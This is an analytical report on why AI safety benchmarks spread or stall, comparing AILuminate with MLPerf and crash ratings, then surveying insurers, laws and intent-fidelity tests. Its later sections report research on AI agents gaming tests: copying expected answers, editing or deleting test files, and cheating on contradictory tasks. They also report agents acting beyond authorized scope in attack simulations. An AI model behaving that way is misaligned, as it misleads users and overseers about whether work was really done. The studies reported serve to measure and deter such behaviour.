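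*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes four scenarios for running a trained model. In one, which imitates a busy website, queries arrive at random and the system must answer nearly all of them within a time limit (15 milliseconds for the harder image task). The system's score is the number of queries per second it can handle while meeting that requirement. For most tasks, the model must also stay within 1% of a reference version's accuracy.

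The test needs enough queries to show that the system really meets the time limit. Reddi and colleagues calculate the number as follows:

margin = (1 − p) ÷ 20

N = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the share of queries that must meet the limit, and z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. If p is 99%, the margin is 0.05 percentage points and N is 262,742. By the same formula, measuring a chatbot's violation rate of about 0.5% to within 0.05 points would take about 132,000 prompts, 11 times as many as AILuminate uses. A speed test can reuse the same images, but a safety test needs different prompts, which someone has to write.

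### Open review by competitors

MLPerf has two divisions. In the closed division, submitters use an equivalent model, the same data and the same quality target, so customers can compare systems directly. In the open division, submitters may change the model to demonstrate new techniques. Of the 595 valid results in the first inference round, 429 were in the open division.

Submitters also have to label each system by availability. A system counts as "available" only if customers can buy or rent it. A company may enter a "preview" system that isn't on sale yet, but it must resubmit it as available soon afterwards, which makes it harder to win with a machine that nobody can buy.

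MLCommons collects results in rounds, typically about six months apart. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit their code and logs, which go on a public website. Other participants can check the entries before MLCommons publishes the results. In the training benchmark, a submitter may copy a competitor's settings for how the model learns and resubmit its own result, provided it changes nothing else. Mattson and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing companies that couldn't afford a long search for the best settings.

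When they reviewed MLPerf's first inference round, Reddi and colleagues found about 40 problems in roughly 180 closed-division results, and they released 166 of the results. Some systems had missed the accuracy target or the time limit, and some submitters had misread the rules. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the entries by hand.

Some checks are meant to catch cheating. To find out whether a system stores its answers, reviewers run it once on images that are all different and once with repeats. If the second run is much faster, the system is probably reusing earlier answers. Another check changes the random order of the queries, in case someone has tuned a system to the official order.

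MLCommons can be this open with MLPerf because knowing the test images in advance doesn't make a chip faster, unless the system stores the answers. Knowing AILuminate's prompts in advance could help a developer a great deal, so copying MLPerf's rules wouldn't be enough to make AILuminate as easy to check.

MLPerf also has no overall score. Both founding papers argue that any weighting of the tasks would be arbitrary, since a customer who needs translation may not care about images. AILuminate has an overall grade, which is easier for buyers to read but gives all developers a single result they might not like.

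### Who enters and who stays away

| Round | Date | Submitting organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v0.5 | October 2019 | 14 |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | 27 |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | 20 |
| Inference v6.0 | April 2026 | 24 |
| Training v6.0 | June 2026 | 24 |

The 2025 figures come from insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) and *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). David Kanter, the head of MLPerf, announced the April 2026 figure in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026). He calls 24 submitters a record, although the same benchmark had 27 in September 2025. He may have been counting differently or forgotten the earlier figure.

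The totals overstate the number of competing chip makers. In the June 2026 training round, MLCommons (2026) listed 24 organizations, many of which build servers or rent out computing power. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* counts 19 partner organizations that took part. Excluding NVIDIA and its partners leaves about four organizations. Neither Intel nor Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, is on the list.

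Google entered one of its own chips, a TPU, in the April 2025 inference round but none in the next two. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show*, taekim criticized the company for this because it was a founding member of MLCommons. Google did enter the November 2026 training round, and it reports that 8,192 of its current TPUs reached the target for one task in 1.70 minutes. Google may have avoided rounds it expected to lose, but it also uses many of its chips itself and so has less need to advertise them than NVIDIA does.

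Companies also skip individual tests. In the April 2026 inference round, only NVIDIA submitted results for every model. AMD left out DeepSeek-R1, the most advanced model, though taekim reports that AMD intended to submit results later. All three big chip makers in that round claimed top spots, but The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) points out that they used different configurations, models and scenarios, so customers could only partly compare the results.

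MLPerf's coverage is therefore patchy too, and its participants choose what to show, much as AI developers do with safety tests. But enough of them enter the same tests for customers to make some direct comparisons. Journalists also write about it when a company like Google stays out of a round, but they rarely write about a missing safety score.

### Why a speed score sells

A customer can use a speed score to estimate savings. In the six months before April 2026, NVIDIA used new software to make one of its systems up to 2.7 times as fast on a DeepSeek-R1 test. At that speed, the same hardware does the work in about 37% of the time, so each unit of output costs about 63% less, which is consistent with NVIDIA's claim of a reduction of more than 60%.

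Companies use the results in their advertising. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced in November 2026 that it had trained one model 2.7 times faster on new NVIDIA hardware than on an older system with the same number of chips. It stressed that it had entered the "available" category of the closed division, which admits only systems that customers can buy or rent. AMD (2026) describes its June entry as a way to show progress on the work its customers care about most. MLCommons helps by publishing a short statement from each submitter, with a note that the statements aren't its own views, as in its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

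A company can benefit from MLPerf without winning. In a 2025 training round, AMD's newest chip only matched NVIDIA's previous generation on a popular test, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. But a customer who can't get enough NVIDIA chips might find that useful to know. Other companies keep entering even though NVIDIA claims 291 wins since 2018, nine times as many as all other submitters combined, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*.

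This is only indirect evidence that buyers rely on MLPerf. Sellers put a good deal of engineering work into their scores, and they would be unlikely to keep doing so if customers ignored the results.

An AILuminate grade is much harder to convert into a dollar amount. If a bank replaces a chatbot that gives violating responses to 0.5% of harmful requests with one that gives them to 0.25%, the value of the switch depends on how many harmful requests its customers make and how much money each violating response costs it, and most banks probably don't know either number.

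MLCommons also keeps MLPerf demanding. Between the first two training rounds, it raised the accuracy target for the image task from 74.9% to 75.9%. Even with the higher target, the fastest 16-chip entries became about 1.3 times as fast on average on the same underlying hardware. In the April 2026 inference round, five of the eleven tests were new or updated. MLCommons can change the tasks fairly easily because everyone still agrees on how to measure time.

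### How crash ratings spread

Crash ratings began without the industry's cooperation. In the late 1970s, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, launched the New Car Assessment Program. The agency bought new cars, crashed them into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 more than the legal standard required, and published the measurements from the dummies inside. Carmakers couldn't refuse to take part, because the agency could buy their cars from dealers.

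Few shoppers could interpret head-injury readings from crash-test dummies, so NHTSA switched to star ratings in the early 1990s. Since 2007, new cars in the United States have had to show the stars on the window sticker, where buyers see them next to the price.

Euro NCAP, a European program backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in 1997. The Rover 100, a small car whose design dated from 1980, received one star out of four. Carmakers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four within months. Rover stopped making the 100 soon afterwards, though it would probably have dropped such an old model soon anyway.

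Both programs later made their tests harder. The US program added side impacts and rollovers, and Euro NCAP added a fifth star and began to rate equipment that helps prevent crashes. Fiat's Punto earned five stars for protecting adults in 2005, but much the same design received no stars in 2017. Changing the tests makes old and new ratings hard to compare, as AILuminate's moving reference system does, but it gives carmakers a reason to keep improving.

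Researchers who compared crash ratings with real accidents have generally found that people in better-rated cars were less likely to die or suffer serious injuries. Careful drivers may prefer safer cars, which could produce the same pattern. Comparing two cars that collided with each other removes some of this problem. Whether higher ratings increase sales is harder to tell, because a new model usually improves in many ways at once. Carmakers do advertise five-star ratings, presumably because they think the ratings help sell cars.

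MLCommons goes further, claiming that rigorous safety testing can transform an industry and that the share of five-star vehicles rose from almost nothing to "86%+ in a large market over several decades." It doesn't name the market or the year, or cite a source, so readers can't check the figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ratings, because governments also tightened safety laws and engineers developed better airbags and car bodies over the same decades.

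The figure also has a less flattering side. If 86% of cars have five stars, the rating is about as saturated as HELM Safety.

### MLPerf, crash tests and AILuminate compared

| | MLPerf | Crash tests | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Speed at a fixed quality | Protection in a crash, and later crash prevention | Share of violating responses, compared with a reference system |
| Who chooses what is tested | The company that enters | The testing program, though carmakers can nominate models | Mostly MLCommons, though sponsors can opt in |
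| Who pays | Entrants run their own tests, and members pay dues | Governments, Euro NCAP's members and sometimes carmakers | MLCommons, from dues and sponsorship |
| Results without consent | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Better score sells the product | Yes, because speed cuts costs | Probably | Little evidence so far |
| How the test is renewed | New tasks and higher targets | Harder crashes and new categories | A moving reference system and reserve prompts |
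| Product changes after rating | Software updates usually make it faster | Little, until a redesign | Often, and the grade may no longer apply |

MLPerf's success shows that a voluntary benchmark can spread if a good score is worth money to companies. NHTSA's crash tests spread although carmakers objected. MLCommons can't count on AILuminate spreading in either way. It tested the four best-known AI developers without being asked, but it has left out other systems when their providers objected. NHTSA could risk annoying carmakers because it never depended on their dues. FAR.AI and Gray Swan work more like a crash-test program than MLCommons does.

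The most important difference may be who benefits from a better product. A faster chip saves its buyer money, and a safer car protects its buyer's family. When a chatbot writes a scam message, the victim is usually a stranger to the company that bought the chatbot. The company may still worry about its reputation or a lawsuit, but that is a weaker reason to pay more for a safer chatbot.

Euro NCAP's history gives some support to this explanation. From the start, Euro NCAP also rated how badly a car would injure a pedestrian, and for years many cars that protected their occupants well scored poorly on this. In 2009 Euro NCAP included pedestrian protection in a single overall rating, so a carmaker could no longer neglect it and still get the top rating. Pedestrian protection may also have been a harder engineering problem, so the slow progress isn't conclusive. But it suggests that a safety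 grade that mostly concerns people other than the buyer spreads more easily as part of a rating that buyers already care about.

Product changes probably matter less, but they do make it harder for AILuminate to become a standard. A crash rating stays useful for years because the maker keeps selling much the same car, whereas an AILuminate grade covers only the exact version of the AI system that MLCommons tested.

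This comparison uses MLPerf and crash tests because they succeeded, so it can't establish what caused them to spread. Many failed ratings may have had the same features. Earlier speed tests for AI systems offer a partial check. Reddi and colleagues list seven, including Stanford's DAWNBench, and say that none had industry-wide input, which left the field without agreed models, metrics or rules. Mattson and colleagues add that DAWNBench gave entrants so much freedom that it was difficult to compare systems fairly. These tests measured something buyers pay for, but that evidently wasn't enough to make them standards.

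AILuminate had the reverse problem, with broad industry input but little proven sales value. MLPerf had both industry input and sales value. This suggests that both help a benchmark become a standard, but the evidence comes from a handful of cases, and MLPerf's founders had an interest in explaining why earlier tests fell short. Industry input isn't always necessary, since crash tests spread without much of it. Voluntary safety and quality labels also have a mixed record, as TRUSTe's privacy seal and the patchy disclosure by American health plans show.

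AILuminate's newness is still the main rival explanation, but MLPerf makes it less convincing. MLPerf began in 2018, and by October 2019 its first inference round had attracted more than 600 entries from 14 organizations, which ran the tests themselves. About two years after version 1.0 of AILuminate, the public grades still cover models from 2024. Crash ratings took longer to catch on, with about 15 years between the first American tests and the first star ratings, but during those years NHTSA kept publishing results for cars on sale at the time.

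## What buyers, insurers, auditors and laws ask for

A developer has a stronger reason to publish a safety score if the score wins contracts, lowers insurance premiums or satisfies a law. So far, buyers, insurers and lawmakers mostly want evidence that a company manages its AI risks, and they let the company or someone it hires choose the tests.

### What businesses say influences them

Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked businesses which laws and standards influence how they handle AI risk. Respondents could choose more than one.

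| Influence | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% |
| US presidential order on AI | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 16% |
| None of these | 12% |
| Other | 4% |

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in it, so they probably know these standards better than a typical buyer. None of the responses came from China. At this sample size, each share has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework could easily be due to chance.

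An organization can call a standard influential without doing much to adopt it. The 36% who chose ISO/IEC 42001 amount to about 180 organizations. Armilla's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025), a page by an AI risk insurer, put the number of certified organizations at just over 200 in the month the survey began. Most of the 180 were therefore probably using the standard as a guide without being certified.

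The survey's answer options didn't include any benchmarks, so the results can't show how many buyers look at safety scores. Armilla claims that a growing number of companies include ISO/IEC 42001 in their supplier requirements, but it gives no figure and benefits if the claim is true. The requirements themselves would be better evidence. Public agencies often publish theirs, so a researcher could count how many agencies ask for a benchmark score and how many ask for an ISO certificate.

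The survey suggests why demand for AILuminate grades might be weak. Respondents most often considered inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) relevant risks, and only 7% chose physical safety. AILuminate doesn't check most answers for accuracy, while five of its 12 hazard categories concern physical harm. Some respondents may have taken "physical safety" to mean robots and machinery, not advice about self-harm. Still, the result is consistent with companies worrying more about harm to themselves than to strangers. AILuminate matches buyers' concerns better on privacy (54%) and intellectual property (51%).

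The most common obstacles to managing AI risk were gaps in knowledge and training (59%), limited budgets (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%). A simple grade could help a company that lacks expertise, although such a company may not know the grade exists. Companies that wanted to use AI agents widely most often cited security and risk as an obstacle (62%). AILuminate's main test can't reassure them much because it doesn't cover agents.

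### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to run a management system for AI. KPMG, which is certified and sells help with certification, lists what this involves. Leaders set policies and assign responsibilities. Staff assess risks, control how AI systems are developed and used, oversee outside suppliers and monitor the results. Internal auditors check the system, and the organization keeps improving it.

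A company can do all this without reaching any particular safety score. Suppose two banks run chatbots. The first allows up to 2% of its chatbot's answers to harmful test prompts to be violating. It tests the chatbot every month, gets 1.9% and files the results. The second sets a limit of 0.5% and gets 0.3%, but skips several of the monthly tests its own policy requires. An auditor could fault the second bank but not the first, although the second bank's chatbot did much better.

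The certificate also covers only the scope the organization defines. A company could certify the AI tools its own staff use and leave out the chatbot it sells, so buyers need to check which systems the certificate covers.

A process standard does have one advantage over a benchmark, because it can cover risks nobody has a test for yet. The second bank's customers may be telling its chatbot things they would normally tell a doctor. The bank could discover this through a good risk assessment but not by running a fixed set of prompts about 12 hazards.

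The NIST framework works in a similar way. It is voluntary guidance that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and it lets each organization choose its own metrics.

Another international series, ISO/IEC 42119, covers AI system testing, and MLCommons says it is extremely active in that work. MLCommons expects the series to provide broad guidelines that benchmarks such as AILuminate turn into specific measurements. If the series develops that way, a company could follow the guidelines using AILuminate, a competitor's test or its own. The series would make testing methods more alike but wouldn't by itself give buyers a common score.

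MLCommons also argues that AI needs measurement more than other technologies do. An engineer can approve a bridge's design because the bridge doesn't change when the hundredth car drives over it, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This is a good reason to test AI systems repeatedly, but not a reason to prefer any one test.

### What insurers want to know

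Insurers lose money when a customer's AI system causes harm, so they could create demand for safety scores, as American fire insurers did for tests of electrical devices. The insurer Armilla bases its decisions on evidence of good governance in line with ISO/IEC 42001 and on a technical evaluation of how well the AI system performs. It works with the certification company A-LIGN on the governance evidence, and customers who go through A-LIGN may qualify for better terms.

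Armilla's page is marketing, and one specialist insurer can't represent the whole industry. The page doesn't list a benchmark or a score that applicants must reach. Armilla started out evaluating AI systems, so it has the skills to run its own tests and some reason to prefer them. An insurer would also want to test the customer's own system, which may have different filters and instructions from the one MLCommons graded.

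The page says that most existing insurance policies are ambiguous about AI or don't mention it, and that large insurers are considering exclusions for generative AI and agents. It also cites research by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry group, which found that more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers want dedicated cover for generative AI. Those buyers may not be willing to pay the price of that cover. Still, if standard policies exclude AI, more companies will have to answer an insurer's questions about it.

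An insurer would have the most reason to ask for a benchmark score if the score predicted claims, but establishing that would take years. Suppose 500 customers use chatbots graded Very Good and make seven claims a year on average, while another 500 use chatbots graded Good and make 14. The difference in one year has a standard error of about √(7 + 14) ≈ 4.6 claims, so a gap of seven could well be chance. The insurer would need three or four years of claims to detect the difference reliably, and by then its customers would have replaced most of the chatbots.

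### What the laws require

None of the main laws on advanced AI tells developers to take a particular behavioral safety benchmark.

| Law | Who chooses the tests | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, within general rules | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| California's 2025 transparency law | The developer | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
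| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer describes how it uses third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The verification organization | Optional |
| California AB 1405 | Sets no tests | Auditors must register from 2029 |

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so no company has to take a test because of it.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a common method. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code lists suitable methods, such as question sets, simulations and attacks by testers, but doesn't prescribe one benchmark. It also calls for independent outside evaluators,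 but a developer can do without them if, for example, its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the law with California's. The final version does not require audits, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's financial services department has broad power to write rules under the act, so it might be able to ask for specific tests later.

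The Illinois General Assembly went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the frameworks must explain how a company complies with industry safety standards, but the act doesn't specify any. Developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," and define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

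From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has substantially complied with the act. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the report with any necessary redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws.

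Such an audit can catch a company that breaks its own rules, but it won't show which company has the safer model. Suppose developer A promises to hold back any model that gives useful help on 5% or more of its weapons questions. Developer B sets its limit at 20% and uses easier questions. If both keep their promises, an auditor could find both compliant. Developers must also publish summaries of their test results in a machine-readable format. This makes the results easier to collect, but a buyer still couldn't compare them if the developers ran different tests.

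AILuminate would be of limited use for this law anyway. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Most of AILuminate's prompts concern smaller harms, and none of them tests what a model does on its own. Gray Swan's tests of weapons-related knowledge and safeguards would be a closer match.

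California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations," which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The state must publish its criteria by 2028. No company has to hire one of these organizations, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework.

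An earlier version of the bill would have gone further toward a common standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a state commission would have published both minimum and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, two organizations could earn the same designation with different benchmarks, and a developer could hire whichever organization it preferred. But the law requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these groups might eventually agree on common tests.

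SB 813 also gives developers a modest reason to seek an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. A developer could cite a good audit in its defense, but a critical one might help the plaintiff.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, and they may not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would impair their independence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

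The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, a site that summarizes public hearings, the chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a registry could lead to audits of uneven quality. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point about standards seems right. AI auditors have no measure of chatbot safety that is as widely accepted as the rules accountants use to check a company's books.

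More audit laws may follow. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit." Members of both parties introduced a federal bill in July. A federal law could replace part of the Illinois law, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the federal standard would have to match the state's audit requirement.

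### Should a law name a benchmark?

Naming a benchmark in law would solve several problems that have held back voluntary scores. Developers could no longer leave out a bad result, and buyers could compare every major model on the same test, as American car buyers can with crash ratings. Auditors would have something definite to check, and guaranteed demand for official results could fund the benchmark's upkeep.

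LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, so political opposition to AI safety rules doesn't fully explain why lawmakers haven't used benchmarks. They may have doubted the existing ones, or nobody may have offered them a suitable one.

Lawmakers also had good reason to worry about how quickly benchmarks become obsolete. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028, at least 19 months later. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. If the Illinois act had named a benchmark with a similar lifespan, it would have been obsolete before the first audit. Lawmakers could amend the act, but until they did, developers would have to keep training for a test that no longer measured much.

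Letting the benchmark's steward update the test automatically would create a different problem. Suppose a law required every chatbot to earn at least Good from AILuminate. When a safer small open model changed the reference system, a legal chatbot could become illegal without any change in its behavior or any vote by lawmakers. An industry-funded private consortium would in effect set the legal limit. Developers could also object that they had failed a secret test, with secret judges, that they could not check.

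A legal pass mark would also magnify the test's other faults. For example, a developer close to the pass mark could comply by making its chatbot refuse more harmless requests. The developer would have less reason to do this if it only had to publish the score, particularly if the law also made it publish how often the chatbot refused such requests.

A law could instead require developers to publish results from a list of tests that a regulator keeps up to date, without setting a pass mark. Each test would expire after a limited time unless the regulator renewed it. This would give buyers comparable scores and make it easier to drop tests that are no longer useful. But the regulator would need enough expertise to judge benchmarks, and companies would lobby for tests they do well on. Even so, this approach seems better than a fixed benchmark or no common test, and New York's rulemaking power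 and California's working groups could be places to start.

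## What a shared benchmark for intent fidelity would need

No shared benchmark seems to exist yet for intent fidelity, the match between what an AI agent does and what its user meant, although several tests cover parts of it. Such a benchmark would be harder to build than AILuminate in one respect, because someone would have to find out what the user wanted. But companies may care more about the results, since an agent that misunderstands its user often harms the company that bought it.

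### Why intent is harder to score than harmful content

AILuminate's guidelines are the same for every user, but in a benchmark for intent fidelity, the right result can differ between two people who type the same words. Two managers might each ask an agent for the cheapest flight to Madrid. One would happily leave at four in the morning to save $50, and the other would be angry to be booked on that flight. An evaluator given only the request and the booking can't tell whether the agent did what the manager wanted.

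More precise requests help only up to a point. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, a proposal on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that nobody can list every limit and exception. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to rule out a bag of raw beans or a cup taken from a stranger, because the friend either knows this or asks.

Asking also has a cost. A sensible agent would ask when

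p × L > q

An agent should ask a question when the time it would save, on average, by preventing a mistake is more than the time the question takes. Suppose a question takes a minute of the user's time. If a mistake takes five minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when the chance of one is above 20%. If a mistake would waste five hours, it should ask when the chance is above about 0.3%. Scoring a question therefore requires some estimate of the stakes, and the right threshold also depends on the user, because some mind interruptions more than others.

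### Tests of cheating

The most developed tests in this area measure reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score. They mostly avoid the problem of unstated wishes, because whoever sets the task writes down what counts as completing it.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes programming tasks from two public benchmarks and changes the automatic tests to contradict the written description. For example, the description might call for a function that returns 4, while the altered test accepts only 5. The instructions told models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by going against them.

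GPT-5 passed 54% of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with contradictory tests, where passing meant cheating. When the model could hand a task over to a human, the rate fell to 9%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. So some of the cheating probably happened because the models had no easy way to stop.

The wording of the instructions mattered even more. On 103 shorter tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. The loosest version asked the model to "pass all tests", so a model that obeyed it was arguably doing part of what the user wanted. But GPT-5 still cheated more than 85% of the time under another version that left out that phrase.

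Some of these failures may be misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified code that contradicted the description by saying it kept older programs working, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or an honest mistake. The difference matters more to a developer trying to fix the model than to a user, who gets the wrong code either way.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 difficult programming problems, nearly all of which a model could solve honestly. It left the tests in the agent's folder, so the agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. Nine of the problems had unfair tests, usually because they rejected valid answers. The three commercial coding agents in the study copied answers in 4 of 435 runs on the other problems and in 9 of 27 runs on the unfair ones. The difference is large, although there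 were only nine unfair problems and some were almost impossible to pass honestly.

The unfair problems were also harder to judge. As a judge, GPT-5 made one error on the clear problems and four on the unfair ones. Gabor and colleagues thought there was a reasonable argument for nearly all of its disputed verdicts on the unfair problems. A benchmark for intent would consist largely of unclear cases like these, so its designers should expect people to disagree with its verdicts.

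The same study shows why cheating and overreach need separate scores. Google's agent several times solved a problem correctly and then deleted the test file, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. Deleting the file wasn't cheating, but it would still annoy a programmer who wanted to keep it.

*ImpossibleBench* measures what models do when a task has no honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether they take shortcuts in longer, realistic tasks that they could complete honestly, which is closer to everyday use. Gray Swan's tracker also uses ordinary tasks, and its results cover much newer models. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others that iAfrica reported.

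| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Because these figures are averages over 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. A buyer would want to know which model it was getting, because it could avoid using the first for the kind of task where it cheats.

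The rates also depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a similar benchmark called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, at 11%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models have some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. Grok cheats a lot in both tests. But a buyer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI would draw opposite conclusions from them, unless the difference comes from the model versions.

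### Tests of vague requests and of scope

Tests of vague requests seem less developed. For example, *Wrong intent inference benchmark v0.8* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, covers only 80 cases in which an assistant might give a plausible answer to the wrong question. With stricter instructions, the number of cases in which the assistant inferred the wrong intent fell from 30 to 4, missed necessary questions fell from 24 to 12, and unnecessary questions fell from 12 to 9. The instructions were the 13th version, so their writer may have tuned them to these cases. The results are weak evidence about AI models in general, but the benchmark usefully counts missed and unnecessary questions separately.

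Scope tests measure whether an agent stays within what its user authorized. The British government's AI Security Institute ran simulations in which an agent could attack a target through software the target relied on, though the agent wasn't authorized to do so. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely to do this than two earlier OpenAI models. Scope is easier to score than the rest of intent when the limits are written down, but many limits are unstated, like the user's other wishes.

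A scope test contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor on both evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

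The test results may not have been OpenAI's only reason for giving up the planned launch, because it was also under pressure after its agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Still, a measure close to intent fidelity contributed to the decision, and no developer is known to have done as much because of an AILuminate grade. OpenAI decided what counted as good enough, and because the measure was private, customers can't use it to compare Astra with a rival's agent.

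The decision also shows that a test of scope alone would miss laziness, which means stopping before a task is complete. A lazy agent would do well on such a test because it rarely does enough to exceed its authority. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness". Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

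### One test item, worked through

Schneier on Security proposes a "genie coefficient", named after the folklore genies who grant wishes in ways people regret. It would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did, judged by what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. The proposal distinguishes agents that take a request too literally from agents that do the right thing but cause damage in the process. It has no test items or results yet. The following invented item shows how the scoring might work.

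On Friday afternoon Maya, who manages a finance team, writes to her agent, "I need next week for the budget. Clear my calendar." The calendar has ten entries. The agent can edit it, answer invitations and ask Maya questions. Her company's software also lets the agent move meetings in her colleagues' calendars, but Maya has never told it to.

Before the test, Maya records what she wants done with each entry. Twenty other people read the same background and write down what they would want in her place and whether they would want the agent to ask first.

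| Entry | What Maya wants | Panel members who agree | Panel members who want a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six routine meetings that colleagues run | Decline | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Picking up her son from school | Keep | 20 of 20 | 1 |
| Dental appointment | Keep | 18 of 20 | 4 |
| Presenting the budget on Friday | Keep | 19 of 20 | 2 |
| Lunch with a client who is flying in | Keep | 11 of 20 | 15 |

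A question counts as needless if fewer than half the panel would have wanted it. The tester runs each agent in a copy of the calendar software and compares every entry before and after. A simple program can do most of this, which is an advantage over AILuminate's secret panel of AI judges. AI judges also struggle with complex tasks. In a study by Zhong and colleagues, they caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the SWE-bench tasks.

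| What the agent does | Entries handled as Maya wanted | Followed the words against the meaning | Did more than she authorized | Asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all ten entries | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about the lunch, but moves two of the routine meetings for everyone | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks about every entry | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Asks about the lunch, but removes the dental appointment | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

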